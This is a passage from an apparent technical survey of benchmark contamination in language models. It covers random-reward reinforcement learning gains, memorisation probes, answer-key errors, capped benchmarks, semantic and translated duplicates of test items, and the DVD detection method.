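Wu and colleagues support this reading. They found that the official chat template, the fixed markup around a user's question, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing them with official or standardised results. A low baseline can make the gain look larger than it is, but it does not explain why random rewards would improve a model's formatting.

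### Clipping, contamination or a strong start

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, the limits are 80% and 120% of the old probability. For a token with a probability of 50%, those limits are 40% and 60%. A token at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%.

Wu and colleagues explain how clipping can reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, even when rewards are random. Random rewards cancel out on average while a token's probability stays within the clipping limits, but outside them clipping leaves a net push back towards the permitted range. A very likely token can cross only the lower limit, so any net push raises its probability.

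*Spurious Rewards* identifies one such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as "code reasoning", in which the model writes a solution as a computer program without running it. In Qwen models, code reasoning is correlated with better mathematics scores. Random and other uninformative rewards raised its frequency from 65% to over 90% of answers.

Wu and colleagues agree that clipping contributes, but they think it mainly makes the model more likely to produce memorised answers. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 solutions as well as the questions, the tokens in those solutions would have high probabilities and clipping would favour them.

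Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary signal is mostly noise that cancels out, while a small bias can add up over hundreds of updates. Their experiment is more convincing. The model often improved with clipping turned off, and sometimes got worse with it on.

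They propose instead that a model gains if it is already strong on the training questions. Suppose it writes G answers to a question, n of them correct. Random rewards then destroy part of the signal that correct rewards would have given to the correct answers. The expected loss is

Expected loss = n × (G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct, 3 if 12 are correct and about 0.9 if 15 are correct. Its variance is a quarter of the loss in each case, so a strong model should fluctuate less during training.

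However, the formula does not explain why a model would improve. The full signal from correct rewards is also n × (G − n) / G, so random rewards remove all of it on average, in strong and weak models alike. A strong model loses less signal, but that does not push it towards correct answers.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen. But Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment can't rule out memorised answers as the cause. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, but that doesn't rule them out either, because a smaller model would probably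 have memorised less.

### A clean benchmark and a look inside the model

If memorised answers cause the gains, random rewards should not help on questions that no model has seen. Wu and colleagues tested this with RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then repeated this with ten-step problems.

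The answers often have many decimal places, so a checker that demanded an exact match would almost never have given a reward. Wu and colleagues used a graded one:

Reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the absolute error of 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.25 and the relative error barely lowers it, so the reward is about 0.75.

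Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversed rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Random and incorrect rewards produced small gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems.

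This shows that random rewards don't help on every kind of mathematics, but it doesn't separate the effect of contamination from that of strong initial performance. Long decimal arithmetic is hard for the model, so Chen and colleagues would also expect random rewards to fail there. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they replaced the training questions with harder ones from past AIME competitions. A better test would use new problems that resemble MATH-500 in style, difficulty and scoring, and on which the untrained model does equally well.

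Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. Both rose for Llama and OLMo. The Qwen model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions, which fits recall better than a general improvement in mathematics.

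Yan and colleagues then traced the effect to layers 18 to 20 of the network. They treated the questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. Restoring part of those layers to their earlier state cut accuracy on the MATH-500 questions in this group from 98% to 86%. Accuracy on a similar group from LiveMathBench, the newer benchmark, stayed at 70%.

The choice of "leaked" questions weakens this evidence. They were questions the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, but an answer can also change in this way because the model has learned to format it, or by luck. The untrained model scored 78% on these questions in the same test, even though it had got them wrong earlier. Restoring the layers therefore removed 12 of the 20 points gained. In a further test with 128 such questions, a method that weakened the suspected memory circuit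 only where it detected signs of leakage reversed 19 of the new successes and left 109. This is good evidence that some of the gain depends on that circuit, but not that all of it comes from memory.

### Gains on problems that cannot have leaked

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. They generated new arithmetic problems and used them to test two versions of OLMo 2 that its developers had published, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, which uses more task-focused material.

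Each version generated a set of answers, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to them. They trained both versions on both sets, so that any difference between the versions could not come from the answers or the rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
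|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The version from mid-training gained more from the same material, so something it had learned in the meantime, other than the answers to these problems, made the random rewards useful. The best scores should be read with some caution, because picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the right answers, which brings back the information that random rewards leave out. The average gain of 13.7 points is a fairer measure.

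In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without it, no run exceeded 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve or an answer to recall, so the instruction must have brought out some general way of working that random rewards could strengthen.

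The review by Gupta and Joshi, which covers work published up to September 2026, reaches no conclusion about the cause because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. Mao and colleagues' paper, which the review does not include, rules out leakage as a complete explanation, but memorised answers may still account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Random rewards seem to strengthen behaviours a model already has, which may include recalling answers, writing code or following a format. A gain from random rewards alone is therefore poor evidence of contamination.

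The dispute also affects research that does not study random rewards. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A new training method can look successful on an old benchmark even if its rewards contain no useful information. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers also report results with random rewards and on benchmarks newer than the model.

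### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in an official answer key are a simpler way to test for memorisation. A memorised answer and a reasoned one are usually the same, but they differ when the key is wrong.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a benchmark in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in context. In one item, the word is "week", in a sentence about talks during "the past week". The answer key gave the sense "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday", although nothing in the sentence suggests that the week starts on Sunday. The correct sense is any period of seven consecutive days.

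Philippov and colleagues started from 4,917 items that another team had revised in 2022. They used a panel of models to flag 363 suspicious items, which three lexicographers then judged independently. If at least two lexicographers agreed on a sense, it became the new label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861. The researchers then scored the same model answers against the old and new labels.

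| System | Score with 2022 labels (%) | Score with corrected labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 95.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9 | 95.2 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 94.9 | +2.8 |
| ConSeC | 84.2 | 84.9 | +0.7 |
| BEM | 79.3 | 79.7 | +0.4 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.1 | 85.2 | −0.9 |

The 3.8-point rise is a net gain of about 185 items, out of the 211 whose labels changed. GPT-5.5 had therefore given the lexicographers' answer on most of these items while the key still listed a different one. If it had been reproducing the 2022 key from memory, its score would have fallen when the labels changed.

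This result is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems. The lexicographers saw an item only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with its label, so if GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label and repeated it, the item would probably never have reached them. The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is better, because Anthropic released that model after the items were selected. Its accuracy on the 211 changed items rose by 75.8 points. But GPT-5.5, another strong model, had already disagreed with the original labels on these items, and strong models often give the same answers.

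The comparison also cannot show whether a model memorised items with correct labels. A model could have memorised hundreds of those and still have worked out the answers to the 211 itself. The result does rule out that GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 got its whole score by reproducing the 2022 key from memory.

The older systems in the lower half of the table show that the test can also fail in the other direction. Their scores hardly changed, and SANDWiCH's fell, so they shared more of the key's mistakes. Systems of this type can pick up the same labelling habits from SemCor, the separate collection of labelled text they usually learn from, so an auditor might suspect them of training on the test when they had not. When Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, it changed 21.3% of the labels. Retraining ConSeC on the new version raised its score on the 2022 test labels from 82.25% to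 87.57%. Many of its earlier errors therefore came from its training corpus, without any leak of test items.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had described a similar effect in other fields. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Correcting the errors did not change the published rankings of the models they studied, but larger image models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse on the same items after correction. On ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the mislabelled items became 6% more prevalent. Northcutt and colleagues regard the larger models' behaviour as generalisation from systematic errors in the data, not ordinary overfitting to the test.

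A benchmark mistake that a model repeats is strong evidence of a leak only if the model could not have learned it elsewhere. The spelling mistake that ERNIE copied from the HumanEval file is a good example because it is specific to that file. A common misconception or a labelling habit is much weaker evidence. Careful benchmarks contain few arbitrary errors, so an auditor who relies on them may have only a handful of useful items.

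### Random answers as a built-in alarm

In *CapBencher*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, the benchmark's creator writes every question to have several equally correct answers, chooses one at random and publishes it as the solution. For example, "Name a planet that has no moons" has two correct answers, Mercury and Venus. If Venus is chosen, a model that knows both answers but has not seen the published solution has a 50% chance of matching it.

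This limits the score that a model can expect without access to the key. Suppose item i has kᵢ valid answers. The published answer is equally likely to be any of them, so no method of choosing can match it with a probability above 1/kᵢ. For a benchmark of N items,

Cap = (1/N) × Σ 1/kᵢ

With two valid answers to every item, the cap is 50%. Better reasoning cannot raise it, because reasoning doesn't reveal how the coin fell.

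An honest model can still exceed the cap by luck. With 500 items, a model that always gives a valid answer would match 250 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11.2 items

A score of 280 is 30 items above the average, or about 2.7 standard errors. A perfect model without access to the key would score at least 280 about once in 240 attempts. An auditor who tests hundreds of models should therefore set a stricter threshold, because this one would produce occasional false alarms.

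The score also gives a rough estimate of how many items leaked. If the model has memorised 60 of the 500 published answers and matches 220 of the other 440 by solving the items, it should match 60 + 220 = 280 in total. Sixty leaked items would therefore be enough to produce this result.

The method works best on models that can solve nearly all the items without memorising them. Suppose a weaker model solves 70% of the items it has not memorised. Without a leak, it would match 175 of the 500 published answers, or 35%. If it memorises 100 of the published answers, it should match those 100 and 140 of the rest, or 48% in total. The leak adds 13 points but leaves the score below the cap, so a score under the cap is not evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

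Adding more valid answers makes the test more sensitive. With four per item, the cap is 25%, and a strong model that had memorised 60 of the published answers would match about 170 of them, while one that had memorised none would match 125. The higher count is 4.6 standard errors above the cap. However, adding valid answers also shrinks the score differences between models that have not memorised any. Two such models that solve 80% and 90% of the items would differ by 10 points on an ordinary benchmark, by 5 points with two valid answers and by 2.5 with four.

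*CapBencher* reports that the method accurately detected overfitting to the test set across a variety of benchmarks, models and training methods, and that the altered benchmarks ranked models in the same order as the originals. Detection needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. But it depends on a truly random choice of which answer to publish. If the creator tends to publish the more obvious answer, a model that also favours it can score above the cap without having seen the test answers. The method also does not work for an old benchmark whose full answers are already public, unless somebody rewrites the questions.

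Altered copies reveal contamination only if they keep the published answer. A French translation of the moon question that still ends in "Vénus" teaches a model the same arbitrary answer, if the model connects it with the English version. If a blogger solves the question independently and writes "Mercury", or lists both planets, the copy may help the model find a valid answer but not the published one. The same applies to a file of new answers written by another model, since about half of them would match the key by chance. Such copies can raise a weak model's score towards the cap but not past it.

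## Reworded and translated copies of test items

Unlike answer noise, rewording changes the wording of the question and keeps the right answer. Reworded copies arise when somebody explains a test question on a blog or translates a dataset. Developers also produce them when they paraphrase their training data with a language model, which many now do to get more text from the same material.

### From a swapped word to a different exercise

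Rewording can be slight or extensive. The table starts with the smallest change to the planet question and ends with a text that is no longer a copy.

| Degree of change | Text in the training data |
|---|---|
| One word swapped | Which planet takes the least time to circle the Sun? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: B. Mercury |
| Paraphrase | Which of these planets has the shortest year? A. Venus. B. Mercury. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer: B. Mercury |
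| Translation | Quelle planète met le moins de temps à faire le tour du Soleil ? A. Vénus. B. Mercure. C. La Terre. D. Mars. Réponse : B. Mercure |
| Semantic duplicate | List Venus, Mercury, Earth and Mars by the length of their year, shortest first. Answer: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars |
| Different exercise | Which planet takes the most time to orbit the Sun? A. Saturn. B. Uranus. C. Neptune. D. Jupiter. Answer: C. Neptune |

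Replacing a single word can hide a copied test item from standard filters. All six 13-grams in the original item include the word "orbit", so a copy that uses "circle" instead shares none of them. The 50-character rule that OpenAI used for GPT-4 would also miss the copy, because every 50-character string in this short item includes "orbit". In a longer item, one replacement would leave many matches, so a filter would probably still catch the copy.

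Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that training on paraphrased test items raises scores and that overlap filters miss these items. Dekoninck and colleagues reported in 2024 that reworded leaks could inflate scores by about 15 points while detectors that judge single items fell to near chance. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2025), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

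A training item is a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues, who use this definition, count a training item as a duplicate if it sets the same task as the test item, sets a broader task that includes that one, or supplies the insight that the test item requires. The relation runs in one direction only. A training item that asks for the order of four planets duplicates a test item that asks only which comes first, but the reverse may not hold.

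One example is an MBPP task that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, which means turning a list of lists into a single plain list. The official solution keeps a stack of lists still to be unpacked, while the duplicate in Olmo 3's training data uses a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share little text, but a programmer who has learned one can solve the other's task.

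### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

To find out how common such items are, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% random sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used an embedding search to compare these texts with every item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. For each test item and each of the five training datasets, they took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1%. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each text was a duplicate of the test item, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs Flash flagged.

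Even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates, and at the lower end of the range almost none were.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. In a sample of 190 pairs that they labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which one task contained the other. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, and errors of this kind add up when each problem has 500 candidates. If the second check still let through one false duplicate in every 350 pairs, about three quarters of the CodeForces problems would have at least one by chance:

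1 − (349/350)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

For 28.4% of CodeForces problems, the most similar text alone was a duplicate. This figure is more reliable, because the same error rate could account for only one or two percentage points of it. The MBPP result holds despite such errors, because about 40% of all the sampled candidates were duplicates.

The search also shows that the usual filters remove few duplicates. The table gives the share of confirmed duplicate pairs that several published methods would have caught.

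| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed (%) | MBPP duplicates removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All tested filters together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters would work on an uncleaned corpus, because the Olmo team had already cleaned this data and may have removed duplicates that the filters would have caught. But a developer who cleans a corpus in the normal way ends up with data like this, and running more filters of the same type would hardly improve it.

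### Training on semantic duplicates

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues made their own duplicates and repeated the experiment they had run with exact copies, training on half of a benchmark and testing on both halves.

The researchers could control the degree of rewording most precisely on MuSR's murder mysteries, because each story comes from a tree of facts that the benchmark's creators published. In the mildest version, a model wrote a new story from the same tree. In the most distant version, the evidence about the innocent suspect changed as well. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote alternative Python solutions, which had to pass the original tests. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories, such as colours with shapes.

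As a comparison, they also finetuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to each benchmark. The table shows how accuracy changed after finetuning. The control for each benchmark is a second one from a related field: TrueDetective's detective stories for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP, and ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Training items | Copied half (points) | Other half (points) | Control (points) |
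|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | New story, same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR | New story, innocent suspect's evidence changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| MuSR | Similar texts | – | +2.6 | −3.2 |
| MBPP | New Python solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MBPP | Similar texts | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, shuffled and with new categories | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
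| ZebraLogic | Similar texts | – | −14.0 | – |

On MuSR, training on thoroughly rewritten mysteries raised scores as much as training on exact copies. The gain was as large for mysteries that the model had not trained on in any form, so nothing suggests that it memorized particular cases. Some of the 20-point gain probably came from the worked reasoning in the training items, which Claude Opus 4.5 generated. A better teacher model produced larger gains.

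On MBPP, most of the gain from exact copies was specific to the copied half. When the copies had new solutions instead, the gain specific to that half shrank to 1.5 points, well within the margin of error, while the other half improved more than it had with exact copies. A model can memorize a solution it sees repeatedly, but varied solutions seem to teach it more about programming.

The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test format. Their explanation fits the other evidence that leaked items help most when they are formatted like the test prompt.

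The similar texts are a control, meant to show that duplicates raise scores and texts on the same topic do not. The comparison is fair for MBPP but very weak for MuSR, because the best match in Olmo 3's data had a similarity of only about 0.4 and the researchers found no problems of that type there. The MuSR result therefore shows only that unrelated text doesn't teach a model to solve murder mysteries. A useful control would have been a set of new mysteries with different facts and the same kind of worked reasoning. The half of the benchmark that wasn't copied partly serves this purpose, and the model gained as much on it as on the copied half.

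### The natural rate and the weak controls

Finetuning on nothing but duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a realistic dose. About 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP item, which gives

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples.

They applied this rate to MuSR. Four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries made 500 duplicates, which replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples. A clean model trained on the original 10,000. After ten passes through the data, the models that had trained on duplicates did better than the clean ones on both halves:

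| Model | Copied half (points) | Other half (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | 3.9 |

The last column estimates the part of the inflation that is specific to the leak, which is between a quarter and a third of the total on the copied items. The rest comes from practice at solving murder mysteries. On the half of the items that weren't copied, training on exact copies raised the Qwen models' scores about as much as training on rewritten ones, but barely raised Olmo 3's.

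The Olmo result is the least secure of the three. After five passes, the clean and contaminated models did equally well on the other half. The gap appeared later, partly because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. For Qwen3.5, the gap was already 12.6 points after five passes.

The duplication rate is also "natural" only for MBPP, whose simple tasks occur all over the internet. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because the rate applies to each item, duplicating 125 items made murder mysteries 5% of the finetuning data. The experiment shows the effect of that much duplication, but it doesn't suggest that published MuSR scores are 10 or 11 points too high.

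The control benchmarks are the weakest part of the argument that these gains are shallow. A flat control score supports that argument only if a broader improvement could have raised the score. Before finetuning, Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and a model could become much better at logic puzzles without knowing any more science.

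HumanEval is the only one of the three controls that closely resembles its benchmark. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, while exact copies lowered it to 49.2%. The best control therefore suggests a real gain in programming ability. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend that developers report a related benchmark beside each target, choosing one on which the model already scores well above chance.

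### Where a leak becomes practice

A training item can be a semantic duplicate regardless of where it came from. For example, flattening a nested list is a standard exercise, and a tutorial that includes it would count as a duplicate even if its writer had never heard of MBPP. Under the rule of Angulo and colleagues, neither that tutorial nor an astronomy textbook would count as a leak.

For MBPP, their rule gives the more sensible result. The benchmark asks for functions that a beginner could write, so a corpus without any duplicates would have to leave out much of what people write about Python. All its problems have duplicates more because the problems are ordinary than because the data was collected carelessly. This duplication should matter little to a company that wants a model to write ordinary functions.

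CodeForces is different because contestants are supposed to find the right algorithm themselves. A training text that supplies the key idea removes most of the difficulty, whoever wrote it. The score may therefore poorly predict how the model would do on a problem that needs a new idea. The situation is similar to that of the genetics benchmark whose source reports were in the training data, and it is a reason to check for duplicates even when nobody copied the test.

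Some training items are test questions with the numbers changed. They come from the benchmark but no longer contain the official answer. A model can learn the method from them, as it would from a textbook exercise, but it can't learn to recall the official answer.

A score can't always show which kind of learning took place. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had GPT-4o invent events and write about them in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o then wrote questions about the facts in those documents. They kept only the questions GPT-4o could not answer without the relevant document and turned them into multiple-choice items.

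The researchers then trained Llama and Gemma models on text that was 95% ordinary web pages and 5% invented documents. No model trained on the questions. Accuracy on the quiz still rose, and it rose more in larger models, as one would expect if they had learned the facts. But when the researchers left a third of the events out of the documents, accuracy rose almost as much on questions about those events, which the models could not have learned about from the documents. The models may have picked up patterns in GPT-4o's output that made some answer options look more plausible than others, or the invented events may have overlapped more than intended.

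Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate the two effects. This matters for anyone who measures contamination with synthetic copies, because if the same model writes both the training material and the test, a gain may come from familiarity with that model's style.

The outlines of the events, which listed names, places and other details, produced the smallest gains, although the models memorised them almost perfectly. There were fewer outlines than documents, so the models trained on each one far more often, which may explain part of the difference. The result still agrees with those on MBPP, where varied solutions helped with new problems and identical copies mostly didn't.

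Whether an exercise similar to a test question is a leak depends on its origin, not on how much leak-specific gain it produces. A paraphrase of a test question with its answer is a leak even if the model learned nothing specific from it. If exercises written independently of the test also counted as leaks, teaching a model anything that a benchmark tests would be contamination.

### Translated copies

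A translation can share almost no words with the original while keeping the question, the options and the letter of the right answer. Yao and colleagues reported in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) that training on such copies raises a model's scores on the English original and that standard detectors miss this contamination.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested this with Arabic. They finetuned four small models on English practice data plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of a benchmark's test items, then gave the models the original English test. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

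| Model | No Arabic items (%) | 10% (%) | 50% (%) | All (%) | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 2.8 |

All four models improved with every increase in the number of translated items. If each translation taught a model only the answer to its own question, 10% of the items should have produced about 10% of the gain, but for Llama they produced half of it. That looks more like the effect of practice with the format, or simply of more training, since the Arabic items were added to a fixed amount of English data. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its improvement may also come from learning the format.

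Mistral shows the reverse pattern, with most of its gain coming from the second half of the items. Practice should have diminishing returns, so memorised answers explain this pattern better, although a single training run could also produce an odd jump. Abbas and colleagues had no in-domain control, such as Arabic translations of questions outside the test, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from the leak itself.

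Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage. Gemma and Llama improved each time more Arabic items were added to the training data, and Qwen3 improved overall, but Mistral's word-overlap score fell from 0.30 to 0.11 when the data included all the Arabic items. A model has less to gain from memorizing the answer because the passage already contains it.

The usual detectors did badly. Min-K%++ had an AUROC between 33% and 44% on MMLU for every model and every amount of Arabic text. TS-Guessing, which asks a model for a hidden wrong option, recovered almost none of the wording, but it did reveal contamination in Llama through the option's position. After the researchers shuffled the options, the version of Llama trained on half the Arabic items gave the hidden option's old position 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Translation doesn't change an option's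 position, so a model can remember it without remembering any English text. The other three models did not show this pattern when trained on half the Arabic items.

Abbas and colleagues propose a different check. They present each question in English, Arabic and French, shuffle the options, and calculate

Consistency = share of questions with the same answer in all three languages

Independent guesses among four options would agree in 1/16 of cases, or about 6%. Consistency rose in all four models after training on the translations. It rose from 27% to 85% for Gemma, but only from 24% to 31% for Mistral, whose test score improved the most.

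This check is too easy to trigger. Any model that knows the material will give the same answer in three languages, so 6% is far too low a baseline for a good model. Gemma's figures suggest another problem. It is right 28% of the time and consistent 85% of the time, so most of its consistent answers must be wrong. A model that answered "B" to nearly every question would produce the same pattern. Abbas and colleagues rightly describe the method as a diagnostic that can't establish what a model trained on.

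### Detecting a reworded copy from the model's answers

Detectors that measure how predictable a test item is find little evidence when a model trained on a reworded copy, because the model never saw the item's exact text. *DVD* (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution; Liang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) instead examines the model's answers, and is designed for copies that keep a problem's logic but change its surface form.

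The auditor has the model answer a question 50 times with some randomness. For each answer of T tokens, the method takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and computes what Liang and colleagues call the synthetic difficulty:

D = (1/T) × Σ log p(token), summed over the 20 least probable tokens

The detection score is the variance of this number over the N = 50 answers:

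DVD(x) = (1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ − average D)²

A high variance counts as a sign of contamination. Liang and colleagues argue that a model with some memory of a problem follows the remembered solution in some answers, so even its least likely words are fairly probable. In other answers, randomness leads it away from that solution and it has to produce a new one. A model with no memory of the problem always has to produce a new solution, so its answers should differ less in difficulty.

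The argument rests on a standard formula for mixtures. Suppose the model follows its memory in a share π of its answers. D then has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² in the remembered answers, and mean μ₂ and variance σ₂² in the improvised ones. The total variance is

Variance = π σ₁² + (1 − π) σ₂² + π (1 − π) (μ₁ − μ₂)²

The last term is the signal of memorization. For example, suppose D averages −0.1 for memorized answers and −0.3 for improvised ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the model always improvises, the variance of D is 0.0025. If it recalls the solution half the time, the variance is 0.0025 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0125, five times as high.

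The formula also implies that DVD should fail when the model remembers the solution every time. In that case π is 1, the last term becomes zero and the variance falls back to 0.0025, so a thoroughly memorised item would look uncontaminated. CDD has the opposite weakness because it works only when a model repeats itself almost word for word, so an auditor might benefit from running both.

Liang and colleagues tested DVD on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. They had GPT-4o rewrite the items by replacing names and objects, moving the problem to a new setting, changing the numbers or rearranging the text. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the rewritten items. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, in per cent. The first two columns show results for training that updated all the weights in one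 pass through the data, and the last two show results for ten passes with LoRA.

| Detector | Omni-MATH, all weights | SuperGPQA, all weights | Omni-MATH, LoRA | SuperGPQA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 72 | 74 | 74 | 72 |
| Min-K%++ | 69 | 44 | 63 | 40 |
| Similarity of answers | 52 | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 52 | 56 | 44 |
| CDD | 50 | 51 | 51 | 56 |

DVD had the best average in every column and was the only method that worked on both benchmarks. It lost one comparison, on Omni-MATH with all weights updated, where Min-K%++ reached 68.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model and DVD reached 66.7%. This contradicts the claim that DVD is consistently better.

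Min-K%++ scores below 50% on SuperGPQA, which means that it ranks the seen items below the unseen ones. Training on a rewritten question should make the original slightly easier to predict, or at worst leave it unchanged, so the two groups probably differed before any training, for instance in length or difficulty. DVD could be detecting part of the same difference. It already performed well in the earliest stages of training, which is consistent with a very sensitive detector but also with a difference that was there from the start. Running DVD on the models before finetuning would show whether it is detecting such a difference, because a sound test should then give an AUROC of about 50%.

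Answer length is a particular concern because the formula adds up the values of only the 20 least likely tokens but divides by the length of the whole answer. If those 20 tokens sum to −40 in two answers, one with 200 tokens and the other with 400, the difficulties are −0.2 and −0.1. A question that sometimes gets a short answer and sometimes a long one will therefore have a high variance even if the model has memorized nothing. Liang and colleagues list this sensitivity among the method's limitations, along with open-ended questions, whose answers naturally vary more.

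DVD also requires token probabilities, and an AUROC of 74% is too low to support an accusation about any one question.

### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

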